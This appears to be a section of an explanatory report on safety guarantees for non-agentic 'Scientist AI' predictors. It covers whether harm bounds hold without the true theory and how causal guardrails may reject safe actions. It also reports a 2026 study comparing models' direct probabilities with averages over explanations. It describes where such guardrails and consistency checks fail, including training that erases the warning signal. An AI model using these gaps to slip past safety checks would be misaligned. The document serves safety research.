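The 2024 harm bounds assume that the true theory has a nonzero prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to the online forum LessWrong, argues that this assumption can't be checked independently, because verifying that the hypothesis space contains an adequate theory of the world would amount to solving the safety problem the bounds were meant to address. The forum's automatic filter rejected the note as machine-written, but readers can check its argument against the work it criticizes.

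The objection is partly right, because the harm bounds no longer follow without the true theory. But a developer can include the true theory without identifying it. A space of all computer programs contains every theory that a computer can express, and the 2026 safety case similarly appeals to the generality of language and code. In such a space, however, any long theory has a tiny prior, which weakens the bounds and makes the search harder. The objection is stronger against a learned sampler, because a theory can have a nonzero prior and still never appear among the sampler's draws.

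When presenting the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues to AI safety researchers online, one co-author anticipated a related complaint, that conservative rules are easy to devise given exact posteriors and the hard part is getting the posteriors. The co-author agreed, and described the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

Another LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that a system can't work out the correct causal model without acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. A guardrail can sometimes work without identifying the correct model, by keeping every causal explanation that fits the data and rejecting any action that one of them predicts is dangerous. But if observation can never rule out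 the explanation that predicts danger, the guardrail may reject a safe action forever. The developer may then need people to safely carry out an experiment to settle the question.

### Comparing direct answers with averages over explanations

Since LawZero's Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over explanations, a developer can check whether the two answers agree. If the explanations z are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the probability of an event X must satisfy

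P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models satisfy this equation without being trained to. Each model received a short set of records, such as a machine's inspection log, and had to infer something the records didn't state, such as which of three faults was present. Potash asked for the probability of X, of each explanation, and of X given each explanation in separate calls, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Potash then measured the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the average.

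Some questions came in three wordings, which made it possible to separate a persistent inconsistency from answers that merely change with the wording.

| Model | Average difference | Persistent part | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
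| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent part can exceed the average difference because it gives more weight to large discrepancies and comes from a subset of the questions. It was clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though small for GPT. For the two most consistent models, GPT and Opus, the direct answer and the average differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average difference, but GLM's came mostly from answers changing with the wording, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's inconsistencies largely remained when Potash reworded the question, and they varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't remove them.

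A large difference is a useful warning. Within every model, answers further from the average tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A developer can compute the difference without knowing the truth, but can't tell from it which answer to trust. Across all questions, averaging over explanations came closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model. Longer reasoning on the same question didn't make the answers more consistent.

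The test could not reveal an omitted explanation because Potash supplied a complete set of alternatives. It also excluded items in which any explanation had a probability below 10 percent, so no explanation was as improbable as K.

At the plant, agreement between the two answers would be informative only if one of them reflected K. If the direct answer is 0.005135 and the average over A and B is 0.000136, they differ by 3.6 in log-odds, which clearly shows that the list of explanations is incomplete. If the network has lost K entirely, both answers are 0.000136, so they agree even though K is missing.

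The scoring also needs changing for rare harms. Potash raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01 before comparing answers, which suits the test's questions but would make 0.005135 and 0.000136 identical. A developer could lower that floor and add "none of these explanations" to the list. A model that partly detects the danger might then give the extra option a 1 percent probability and predict substantial harm under it, which would justify a further search. But the models' probabilities for a full set of explanations typically added up to between 0.98 and 1.02, so a single answer of 1 percent may be little more than noise.

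Training a network to make the two answers agree could remove the warning. If the Explainer never proposes K, the average stays at 0.000136, and training may lower a correct direct answer of 0.005135 to match it. A developer could guard against this by recording the direct answers before this training and investigating any harm estimate that falls sharply afterwards.
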